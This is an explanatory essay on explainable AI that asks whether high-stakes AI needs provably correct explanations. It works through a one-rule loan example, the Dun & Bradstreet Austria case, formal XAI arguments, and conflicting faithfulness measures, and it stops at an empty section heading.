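# Correct explanations and good explanations: does trustworthy AI need explanations that are proved correct?

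## Background: two demands on an explanation of an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining what AI systems do and why. The need for it comes from machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. The resulting models can be very accurate, but even their builders often cannot tell why a model gave one output rather than another. Banks use such models to predict credit risk and hospitals use them to support diagnoses, so applicants, patients and regulators ask for reasons.

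An explanation of an AI system's output can be correct, meaning that it accurately states why the system produced that output. It can also be good, meaning that it serves the person who receives it, above all by helping them understand. Some researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with mathematically proving properties of programs, hold that high-stakes uses require explanations that are proved correct.

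### What an explanation is about, and whom it is for

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions of an explanation and derived a single definition from them. They define an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of some matter. That person represents a target group, and the explanation is given in a particular context and for a particular goal. Their running example is a smart coffee machine, whose owner and repairer would want different explanations of the same failed order. The definition does not require the information to be true, so a false explanation that made the owner feel they understood the failure might satisfy it. Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition.

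An explanation may cover one output or the system's general behaviour. Zhong (2026, *GFGE*) opens with a loan applicant who wants to know why the system refused the application, whether the refusal was fair and what would change the outcome. An auditor at the bank may instead want to know what drives refusals across all applicants.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts the recipients of explanations into developers, validators, operators and subjects. Developers debug the model and need technical detail that is faithful to its internals. Validators, who include regulators, need a structured explanation that they can check against a legal standard. Operators, such as loan officers with a queue of applications, need an explanation they can act on quickly. Subjects, the people affected by the decision, need an explanation plain enough to let them contest the decision or do something about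 it.

These needs conflicted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a woman, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a bad risk. A Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to tell her. The expert's minimum included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. The Court of Justice, however, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an explanation, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

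With a large model, even the expert would get little from the raw material. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the full weights of its language model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to compute its outputs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. A person reading one per second would need about 89,000 years and would learn nothing about why the model answered as it did, because the numbers are unlabelled and the behaviour comes from all of them together. Anthropic has complete access to the weights of its own models, yet its interpretability team still introduces its research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying that "nobody really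 knows how they work internally". Making a model visible does not ensure that a recipient understands it; as Zhong puts it, one has to find that out by observation.

### A lender with one rule

An example small enough to check by hand will be useful throughout. A lender decides on loans by this rule:

approve if (steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor

Ana has a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if she does not. The lender approves her loan. Ben has a steady income but a bad record and no guarantor, and the lender refuses him. Income, record and guarantor are the model's features, the inputs it uses. In practice the lender might use a neural network that behaves this way but that nobody can read. Here we can read the rule, and any claim about it is either true or false.

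### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its importance to one output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing these scores, which for images usually appear as a heat map over the picture. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages what each feature contributes across combinations of the others. For Ana, the calculation starts with an applicant who has none of her three advantages and adds them one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Adding the guarantor changes the refusal to an approval in four of the orders, adding the income does so in one, and adding the record does so in one. Her scores are therefore 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for income and record.

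Another form of explanation picks out a set of features. Ana's guarantor is enough for approval, whatever her income and record. Her income and record together are also enough, so her approval has two such explanations, both true. For Ben, the set is his bad record and his lack of a guarantor, which together lead to rejection whatever his income. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation if it guarantees the output and contains no unnecessary features.

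A contrastive explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Ben would have got his loan with a clean record or with a guarantor. The Court of Justice of the European Union singled out this form of explanation in CK's case, suggesting that it could be transparent enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

The last form is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "We refused your application because of your credit record and because you have no guarantor." Language models now write such sentences easily. They can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as a separate form. A false explanation can read just as well as a true one. If the letter had wrongly given Ben's income as the reason, he might have taken a second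 job that could not help him.

Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact for a model that nobody can read. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. According to Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, some scholars think opaque models outperform simple ones only marginally, and many applications in finance already rely on trees.

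Such models quickly become hard to read as they grow, though. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a tree 40 questions deep that is cut back to 10 so that people can follow it. The shorter tree no longer matches the original exactly. A supposedly readable model also may not be readable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on language-processing models, insist that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism in neural networks that weights parts of the input. Researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

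### Correct, good and merely convincing

The same paper by Jacovi and Goldberg is the usual reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness, here called correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg credit earlier work, including Herman's, which had separated descriptive explanations, made to match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user. They added the criticism that researchers kept conflating faithfulness and plausibility, often without saying which one they had measured.

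A plausible explanation is not necessarily a good one either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can convince people even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong, and concludes that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. Sun therefore treats utility as a separate, third quality, defined as whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

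A correct explanation is not always useful, and an explanation can fail to be correct in more than one way. There are therefore four cases to distinguish.

*Correct and helpful.* An image classifier identified pictures of horses using a copyright watermark that many of them happened to carry. A heat map accurately showed this, and as Longo and colleagues observe, anyone who sees such a map understands at once that the classifier may not work properly.

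An explanation can be correct but useless because it is too large for anyone to interpret. Suppose a lender's form has a hundred questions, and the lender sends a refused applicant a true list of the eighty answers that together settled the decision. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), which tested explanations of several kinds of model, reports that this problem occurs in practice.

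Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that sounds right but misstates how the model reached that prediction. The judge believes it describes the model's reasoning, and the error has legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case.

CK seems to have received an explanation that was both wrong and useless. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient for her to understand her score. The Vienna court later saw clear indications that the information was also false, since it gave her a very good credit standing while the actual profiling had marked her as unable to pay. The Court of Justice did not settle whether it was false.

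Correctness needs its own measures, because an explanation can help users even when it is wrong. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system explains a text classifier by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. Yet the highlights are supposed to show what mattered to the classifier, and they were chosen at random. Asking people to rate the explanations would not measure correctness either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

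Correctness alone may not be enough either. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) connects this issue to an old division in philosophy. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, so a boy given a scientific paper that correctly answers his question has received an explanation even if he cannot follow it. Pragmatic theories also take the listener into account. For example, a picture of humans descending from apes is strictly false, because both descend from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but it may help a kindergartner grasp evolution better than the exact account would.

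### Trusted, trustworthy and high-stakes

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing they rely on. The argument about proof depends on this distinction. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on it. They also agree that both trust and trustworthiness depend on context, so a person may reasonably trust a system with one task and not with another.

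*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the idea more exact by introducing a contract, meaning any explicit or implicit commitment about how the system will behave. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it is trustworthy in this sense and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust therefore requires some risk, such as the loan officer's risk that a borrower will default or the applicant's risk of losing a loan they deserved.

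People may trust an untrustworthy system or fail to trust a trustworthy one. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. If Ana trusts the lender's system because its website looks expensive, making the model worse will not change her mind, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. A wrong but convincing explanation produces unwarranted trust in much the same way.

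Longo and colleagues found contradictory accounts in the literature of how explanation relates to trustworthiness. Some authors treat trustworthiness as the goal of explanation, while others treat explanation as one ingredient of trustworthiness.

A decision is "high-stakes" if a mistake can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or legal position. Examples include a medical diagnosis and a prediction that keeps a defendant in prison. For decisions about individuals, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a workable criterion. It concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The sum of money involved is a poor guide to the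 stakes. CK's phone contract would have cost her €10 a month, and the Court still held that she had a right to an explanation.

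## The argument that only proved explanations suffice

Researchers have argued that explanations should be proved correct both for machines with many parts, such as cars and household robots, and for single machine-learning models, such as one that decides on loans. They mean slightly different things by proof and differ in how much they claim for it.

### A vacuum cleaner that explains itself

*From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (Schwammberger, 2024) has the subtitle "Only Provably Correct Explanations can Save the World". Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner with software that processes sensor readings, a unit that communicates with the smart home, a behaviour model that sends the robot back to its charging station, and an AI component that learns a map of the rooms. Suppose the robot skips a room and its owner wants to know why. A faulty sensor may have spoiled the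 map, or the robot may have met a cable on the threshold that it could not cross. An explanation of the map-learning component alone would miss the cable, so Schwammberger wants explanations that cover the whole system. Engineers could not write them all by hand, because the system is too complex, people make mistakes, and the robot keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

She proposes that software should extract explanations from models that engineers already produce when designing a system, such as architecture diagrams and communication protocols. Each explanation is at first a formal expression, such as "because(C, and(x2, y2))", which could mean that the robot braked because an obstacle was in the way and something obscured a sensor. Such an expression has none of the ambiguity of ordinary language, and engineers can check it with existing verification techniques. Under her first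 definition, this internal, machine-readable explanation is correct if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and descriptions of its environment.

Requiring proof is stricter than requiring faithfulness. A neighbour who correctly guesses that the cable stopped the robot has stated the true cause. But if nobody can prove the models of the robot correct, no explanation of its behaviour meets the definition, however accurate. The map-learning component is a black box, and Schwammberger lists explanations of probabilistic AI among the remaining challenges.

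Her second definition says that an explanation is good if it stems from a correct explanation and measurably helps a group of recipients to understand the matter. Engineers derive the internal explanation and prove it correct, social scientists work out how to present it to an owner, an engineer or a court, and user studies measure whether it helps. Formal correctness "is not enough", according to the text, so the "only" in the subtitle means that correctness is necessary but not sufficient.

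Schwammberger made correctness part of her definition of a good explanation, rather than showing by experiment that good explanations must be correct. She calls her paper visionary, and it reports no user study. Its method for extracting explanations was still conceptual, with example applications to a driving controller and to digital twins, which are software replicas of physical systems. Her most practical reason for demanding proof is that lawyers, courts and regulators need explanations they can verify when they assign liability or decide whether to allow a system on the market.

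In *In Terms of Explainability*, Schwammberger and her co-authors want to add provable correctness to the definition of an explanation, so unproved information would not count as one. Yet they concede in their conclusion that explanations do not strictly need this quality, and say only that explanations based on false information are undesirable. They also require explanations to follow from provably correct models, including models of the system's surroundings, but note that a model of the surroundings always idealises and so can hardly be completely correct. On a strict reading, few explanations of a robot in a real home would qualify.

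### Two applicants, one reason

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) starts with a story set in a pub. A bank has just approved Bessie's loan and refused Clive's. Clive tells her that the bank's AI gave his age range of 30 to 45 and his income range of 50,000 to 70,000 as the reasons. Bessie is baffled, because the AI gave exactly the same reasons for approving her loan. Clive sues every bank that uses the system, with help from Bessie, who is a lawyer.

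The same could happen to Ana and Ben. If the lender told Ana that it approved her because of her steady income, Ben could reply that he has one too. An abductive explanation rules this out because the feature values it names guarantee the same decision from the model for anyone who shares them. Ana's guarantor is such an explanation, so the model approves every applicant who has one.

Bessie and Clive are fictional, but *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) describes a real counterpart. A model trained to classify animals labelled a pit viper a reptile. Ignatiev explained this label with Anchors, a heuristic method, which means its explanations are not guaranteed to be correct. The explanation was that the animal had no hair, milk, teeth or fins (the dataset, oddly, listed the viper as toothless). But a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model labelled it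 an amphibian. A logic-based method instead produced six conditions that guarantee the label "reptile". They include having a tail and no legs, so the toad, which has four legs and no tail, doesn't meet them.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that such clashes affected up to 99.7% of heuristic explanations for some datasets and models. But this figure counts any clashing combination of values that the model accepts, even if no real applicant has it. They conclude that in high-risk situations formal methods are "the only viable alternative". A defender of Anchors could reply that its explanations are only meant to hold for cases close to the one in question. Ignatiev acknowledges this reply but doubts that such explanations are much use to a human decision-maker. Whether Clive's explanation was wrong therefore depends on which cases it was meant to cover.

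In July 2026 Marques-Silva restated the case in an invited talk at SAT, a conference about programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The written version, *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026), calls guaranteed rigour "paramount in high-stakes uses of AI". In the slides for another talk two days later, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, he called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors "a myth".

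### The argument in five premises

None of these papers sets out the whole argument step by step, but together they support the following reconstruction:

1. In high-stakes uses people act on explanations, so wrong explanations do harm.
2. Explanations without a guarantee are wrong too often.
3. A proof removes that risk.
4. An explanation must be correct to be good.
5. Nothing other than proof gives enough ground for trust.

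The conclusion is that high-stakes uses of AI require provably correct explanations. The premises are of very different kinds, and no single experiment could settle them all.

To find out whether people act on explanations, researchers have to watch or ask the people who use them. In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Nearly a quarter had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not evaluated whether they were, so errors could easily have gone unnoticed. But the paper also argues that people often generate explanations and discard them without taking any meaningful action, and an unused explanation does little harm. Correct explanations can also do harm. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*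 (2026) cites research in which people drew wrong conclusions from explanations, partly because the explanations did not mean what people would intuitively expect.

Researchers can test the second premise by generating heuristic explanations for many cases, using a model whose behaviour a program can analyse exactly, and counting how many are wrong. How many is too many depends on the stakes. An error rate of one in twenty might be tolerable for a vacuum cleaner but not for a prison sentence. Constructed examples are weaker evidence. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents small models in which the only feature that matters to an output gets a SHAP score of zero, while features that do not matter get nonzero scores. The scores were computed exactly, so the fault lies in the definition of the score, not in an approximation.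 Such examples prove that SHAP can mislead, but not how often it does so for the models that banks actually use.

Testing the claim that a proof removes the risk takes both mathematics and inspection of the software. A valid derivation guarantees that its conclusion holds for the formal model, but the program that produces the derivation may still have bugs. Marques-Silva reports that researchers have found some in publicly available tools of this kind, and he says that the guarantees only matter if people can check the tools. Ignatiev describes one remedy, which is to have the program write out its proof so that others can validate it independently. This check would not help if the formal model differed from the system in use, or if the recipient misread a true statement.

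The fourth premise is true by definition under Schwammberger's account of goodness. If "good" only means that an explanation helps someone understand, experiments could refute the premise by finding false explanations that help, as the simplified picture of human evolution may help a kindergartner. Moshkovitz and colleagues more cautiously hold that explanations need to be faithful in most cases, but that faithfulness alone is not enough because a correct explanation may be too coarse to give any insight. The fourth premise requires only that an explanation be correct. The heat map that exposed the copyright watermark on the horse pictures was correct, although nobody had proved it. Requiring proof depends on the further claim that people have no other adequate way to tell whether an explanation is correct.

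That claim, the fifth premise, is the hardest to establish, because a single adequate alternative would refute it. The main candidate is a model simple enough to read. Marques-Silva writes that proposals to use such models have been "largely discredited", partly because their explanations can be needlessly long. In a second story by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, a bank's new interpretable AI gives such explanations, and loan applicants complain that they are obscure. The story reflects experiments on decision trees, in which often more than 80% of the paths through a tree contained unnecessary conditions. But a path with an unnecessary condition still guarantees the output, so this objection is about length, not correctness. A program can also quickly remove the unnecessary conditions from a tree's explanations, so readable models and proofs work well together. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who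 include Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of readable models, still prefer such models when they are feasible.

Another possible standard is agreement: according to *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), people can reasonably trust explanation methods only if each method is consistent with itself and with the others. This standard is much weaker than proof, since several methods could share the same error. Defenders of SHAP appeal instead to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a passage that mentions its contribution to scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations, and they answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They are right about the citations, which are only evidence that many people use the method. If later experiments independently confirmed a discovery made with SHAP, that would be better evidence for trusting it, at least for that use.

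People can sometimes also check a system's information for themselves. Leue and colleagues imagine an ambulance driver who asks a traffic management system for the safest way through a junction that he cannot see clearly. They argue that the system must be able to prove its information correct if he is to trust it. But in their scenario the system also sends him live pictures of the junction so that he can verify the route.

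### Necessary, sufficient or preferable

The case for proof can end in three conclusions of different strength, and readers of a slogan like Schwammberger's may confuse them.

| Conclusion | What it says | Who comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is necessary | An explanation without proof is not acceptable | Marques-Silva, Ignatiev, Schwammberger |
| Proof is sufficient | A proved explanation needs nothing more | Ignatiev, for trust in the explanation itself |
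| Proof is preferable | Use a proved explanation where one is available | Leue and colleagues, in their concessions |

Most of these researchers hold that proof is necessary. Ignatiev calls the logic-based approach "indispensable" for explanations that people can trust. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, writes that trustable machine learning requires rigorous explanations and that using other methods in high-risk domains fosters distrust. Schwammberger extends the requirement beyond high-stakes systems, since her definition of a good explanation covers vacuum cleaners as well as cars.

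Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conceded in 2022 that efficient methods for neural networks were still missing, and in 2026 Marques-Silva saw no improvement since 2019 for explanations of neural networks that hold over all inputs. If explanations must be proved to hold over all inputs, a hospital that reads scans with a large neural network must give up either the network or the explanations.

Hardly anyone claims that proof is sufficient. Ignatiev comes closest, remarking that provable correctness for every possible input makes explanations "trustable", but he is talking about the explanation, not the system. If a proof showed that a lender refused an applicant because she was a woman, she could trust the explanation but would have good reason not to trust the lender. Schwammberger rejects sufficiency outright, and Marques-Silva admits that exact explanations can be much larger than a person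 can understand. The five premises would not support sufficiency anyway. Under them, a good explanation must be correct, but sufficiency requires every correct explanation to be good, and a true list of eighty answers from a loan form is correct without being good.

The weaker claim that proof is preferable does not require the fifth premise, only that proofs prevent errors that matter and are worth the effort. A heuristic explanation could then be enough where no proof was available. Leue and colleagues come close to this position when they call correctness desirable but not strictly necessary. Marques-Silva does not go that far, but he accepts weaker guarantees in *Logic-Based Explainability*. An explanation may hold with high probability instead of always, which can make it shorter, or hold only for inputs close to the case in question, which makes larger neural networks manageable.

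Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for even less. They want researchers to define precisely which properties an explanation must have and test for them rigorously. By that standard, the hospital could keep both its network and its heat maps if someone had tested whether the heat maps matched what the network did and whether they helped the doctors who read them.

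## What it means for an explanation to be correct

To test whether a heat map matches what a network did, researchers first have to decide what counts as a match. They have not agreed on this, and the same explanation can pass one of two widely used tests and fail the other.

### What an explanation could match

Suppose the lender writes to Ana, "We approved your loan because you have a guarantor." We can read this as a statement about the model's input-output behaviour, or which decision each applicant gets. On that reading it is correct, because the model approves everyone who has a guarantor.

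The sentence could also describe the model's internal computation. Many programming languages evaluate a condition like the lender's from left to right and stop as soon as the result is certain. Ana's steady income and clean record are enough to decide the result, so the program would approve her without checking whether she had a guarantor. The sentence would then be false as a description of the steps the program took.

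An explanation can also be judged against the system's specification. The bank's written policy might let a guarantor make up for a missing income but never for a bad record, so that a guarantor alone is never enough. A programmer might then put the brackets in the wrong place when coding it. Potyka, Yin and Toni, in *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, hold that a faithful explanation describes what the model does, which may not be what people want it to do. An explanation taken from the policy would hide the programmer's mistake. Schwammberger's demand for provably correct design models guards against this risk.

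Finally, the sentence could be about the world. The bank presumably asks for guarantors because it expects borrowers who have them to repay. If those borrowers default as often as anyone else, the sentence describes the model correctly but gives a poor reason to lend. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss the same problem in science, where researchers explain a model of a phenomenon in the hope of learning about the phenomenon. They argue that better models and explanations cannot solve it. Accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither shows how the phenomenon works. Even a perfect explanation of a perfect predictor yields only a hypothesis, which needs independent evidence to support it.

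Most measures of correctness concern the model's behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, want explanations to match the model's computation as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the model's internal mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) spells this out for each layer of the network, where the intermediate values that the explanation implies should be close to the values the network computes.

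This standard is hard to apply. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for explanations of a simple type of neural network and found many circuits, or parts of the network, that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network nonetheless has one true internal explanation. If they are right, the usual tests are too weak to identify it.

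### Three measures applied to Ana

Many measures of behaviour work by changing the input and observing the output. Let s(x) be the model's score on input x for the output being explained. For most classifiers this is a probability, but for the lender it is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Removing a feature from Ana's application means treating it as absent, so removing her guarantor leaves an applicant without one.

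DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for models that classify text. Their benchmark includes film reviews, for example, which a model labels as positive or negative. The explanation is a rationale R, a selection of words that supposedly led to the label. Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears if the model sees only the rationale:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

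Lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears if the model sees everything except the rationale:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Here higher is better, because removing the real reasons ought to hurt.

If the rationale for Ana's approval is "guarantor", the model still approves her when only the guarantor is kept, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, a perfect result. With the guarantor removed, her income and record still get her the loan, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result for an approval. The rationale "income and record" gets the same two scores. "Guarantor and income" scores perfectly on both measures, because an applicant with neither is refused whatever her record. A list of all three features also scores perfectly, even though it doesn't narrow down the features. DeYoung and colleagues also average their scores over rationales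 of different lengths, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%.

The third measure, infidelity, is for feature attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the attribution φ as a set of predictions about what happens to the score when someone changes the input by an amount I:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

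The term φ·I is the predicted drop in the score, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. A lower value of the whole measure is better. For Ana, whose features are all either present or absent, the predicted drop is the sum of the scores of the features removed.

Ana's Shapley scores were 1/6 for income, 1/6 for record and 2/3 for the guarantor. Suppose we remove one feature at a time, each equally often. The model approves her every time, so the actual drop is always 0, while the predicted drops are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The infidelity, which is the average squared error, is (1/36 + 1/36 + 16/36) / 3 = 1/6. An attribution that scored all three features zero would have an infidelity of 0 and would therefore rate better, even though it implies that nothing about Ana mattered.

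Now suppose we remove all three features together. The actual drop is 1 and the Shapley scores correctly predict 1, so their infidelity is 0. The all-zero attribution predicts no drop, so its infidelity is 1. The ranking is now reversed, although the model, the applicant and the two attributions are the same. Yeh and colleagues regard the freedom to choose which changes to test as an advantage. They prove that several well-known explanation methods, including the Shapley value, each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. A low infidelity therefore means little to someone who does not know which changes the testers made.

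Testers must also choose what "removed" means. The meaning is obvious for a guarantor, but with a photograph they may black out a patch, blur it or fill it with random colours. The altered picture is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the patch mattered.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this strangeness by adding a component that detects whether a text is whole or has been cut up for the test. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised the combined sufficiency and comprehensiveness score of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 1.00 without changing the accuracy of the model's answers. On a set of medical trial reports, it raised the score of even randomly chosen words from −0.16 to 0.50, whereas LIME had scored 0.01 without the added component.

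### Opposite rankings

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is a single example, in which a model has four features, all present, and gives the input a score of 20. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The example compares three attributions of the score. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attribution scores.

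| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution best. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But it does worst on the other two measures, because feature 1 has most of its effect in combination with features 3 and 4. Without those, features 1 and 2 together score only 1 point out of 20.

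The model is also a reasonable one, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But an example built for a proof doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) offers some evidence from explanations that language models wrote for their own answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, two measures of faithfulness disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

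Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested measures for heat maps using reliability tests that psychologists use to check whether questionnaires measure anything consistently. They found that the measures could be unreliable and inconsistent, and that differences in how researchers calculated them significantly affected the results. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four measures, including infidelity, on a transparent model for which the right explanations were known. Shanklin and colleagues quote its conclusion that such measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

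*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications on ways to evaluate explanations automatically and sorted their proposals into 41 groups, not all of which concern faithfulness.

### One concept or several?

Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement has a respectable cause. They show that eight existing measures, including the three above, differ only in three choices:

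1. which altered inputs to compare with the original;
2. what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
3. how to combine the results into one number.

Sufficiency is a single comparison between the model's score on the full input and its score on the rationale alone. The result is good if the score stays high. Infidelity is the average prediction error over a set of comparisons that may run to thousands, and smaller errors are better.

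On their view, faithfulness is a single concept that is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a list of features or scores can be read as different claims. "Guarantor" could mean that Ana's approval depended on her guarantor, which is false, or that her guarantor was enough for approval, which is true. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second, so their results for Ana do not conflict. An auditor should therefore ask what claim the explanation is used to make, as Shanklin and colleagues do for the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants, and pick the measure that tests it.

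The rival view is that the measures track different things and that calling them all "faithfulness" makes them look more unified than they are. Shanklin and colleagues themselves read Tomsett's results as showing that measures for heat maps do not capture the same notion of fidelity. Their case for a single concept also depends partly on which measures they include. Their scheme covers only measures that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This excludes measures that retrain the model or look inside it, so it is not surprising that the remaining ones share a standard of accuracy.

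A version of the lender's program that read the guarantor field first would make exactly the same decisions as one that read it last, so comparing their outputs could not reveal which of them approved Ana. People who want to know what the program did and people who want to know how it behaves disagree about which facts matter, and specifying the comparisons more carefully would not settle the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a disagreement about the concept itself, and they limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales, where their account is convincing.

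The two views lead to somewhat different advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another, and recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible for comparing explanation methods in general. For a particular explanation given to a particular person, it seems better to work out what that person will take it to mean. Averaging the measures would be a mistake on either view, because the average would not correspond to any claim that Ana could check.

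### Soundness and completeness

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh and Cyras, 2025) divides correctness differently, into soundness and completeness. Explanations are sound if the model behaves as they describe, and complete if they can be given for the model's outputs on any input. The paper defines both properties, with at least one measure for each, for feature scores, rules and counterfactuals (a kind of contrastive explanation).

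Suppose the lender explains its approvals with one rule, "We approve applicants who have a guarantor." The rule is sound because the model never refuses such an applicant. It is not complete, because it does not cover the approval of someone who has a steady income and a clean record but no guarantor. The rule "We approve applicants with a steady income" is unsound, as Ben found out. An applicant may need only soundness, but an auditor would want completeness too, because a lender that gave only sound explanations could still leave every awkward case unexplained.

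Different papers use these words differently. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) describes correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth", which is close to what Singh and Cyras mean. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), however, completeness is how well an explanation generalises to other cases. Yeh and colleagues use completeness to mean that the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for some baseline, as Ana's scores add up to 1.

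Definitions of soundness also vary. Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call an explanation sound if it contains enough information to explain the prediction causally. They also prove that no method of scoring features can have four desirable properties at once, including completeness and independence from the choice of baseline. Customers therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of "sound and complete" explanations unless the vendor defines both terms.

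### A feature that helps the model but says nothing about the outcome

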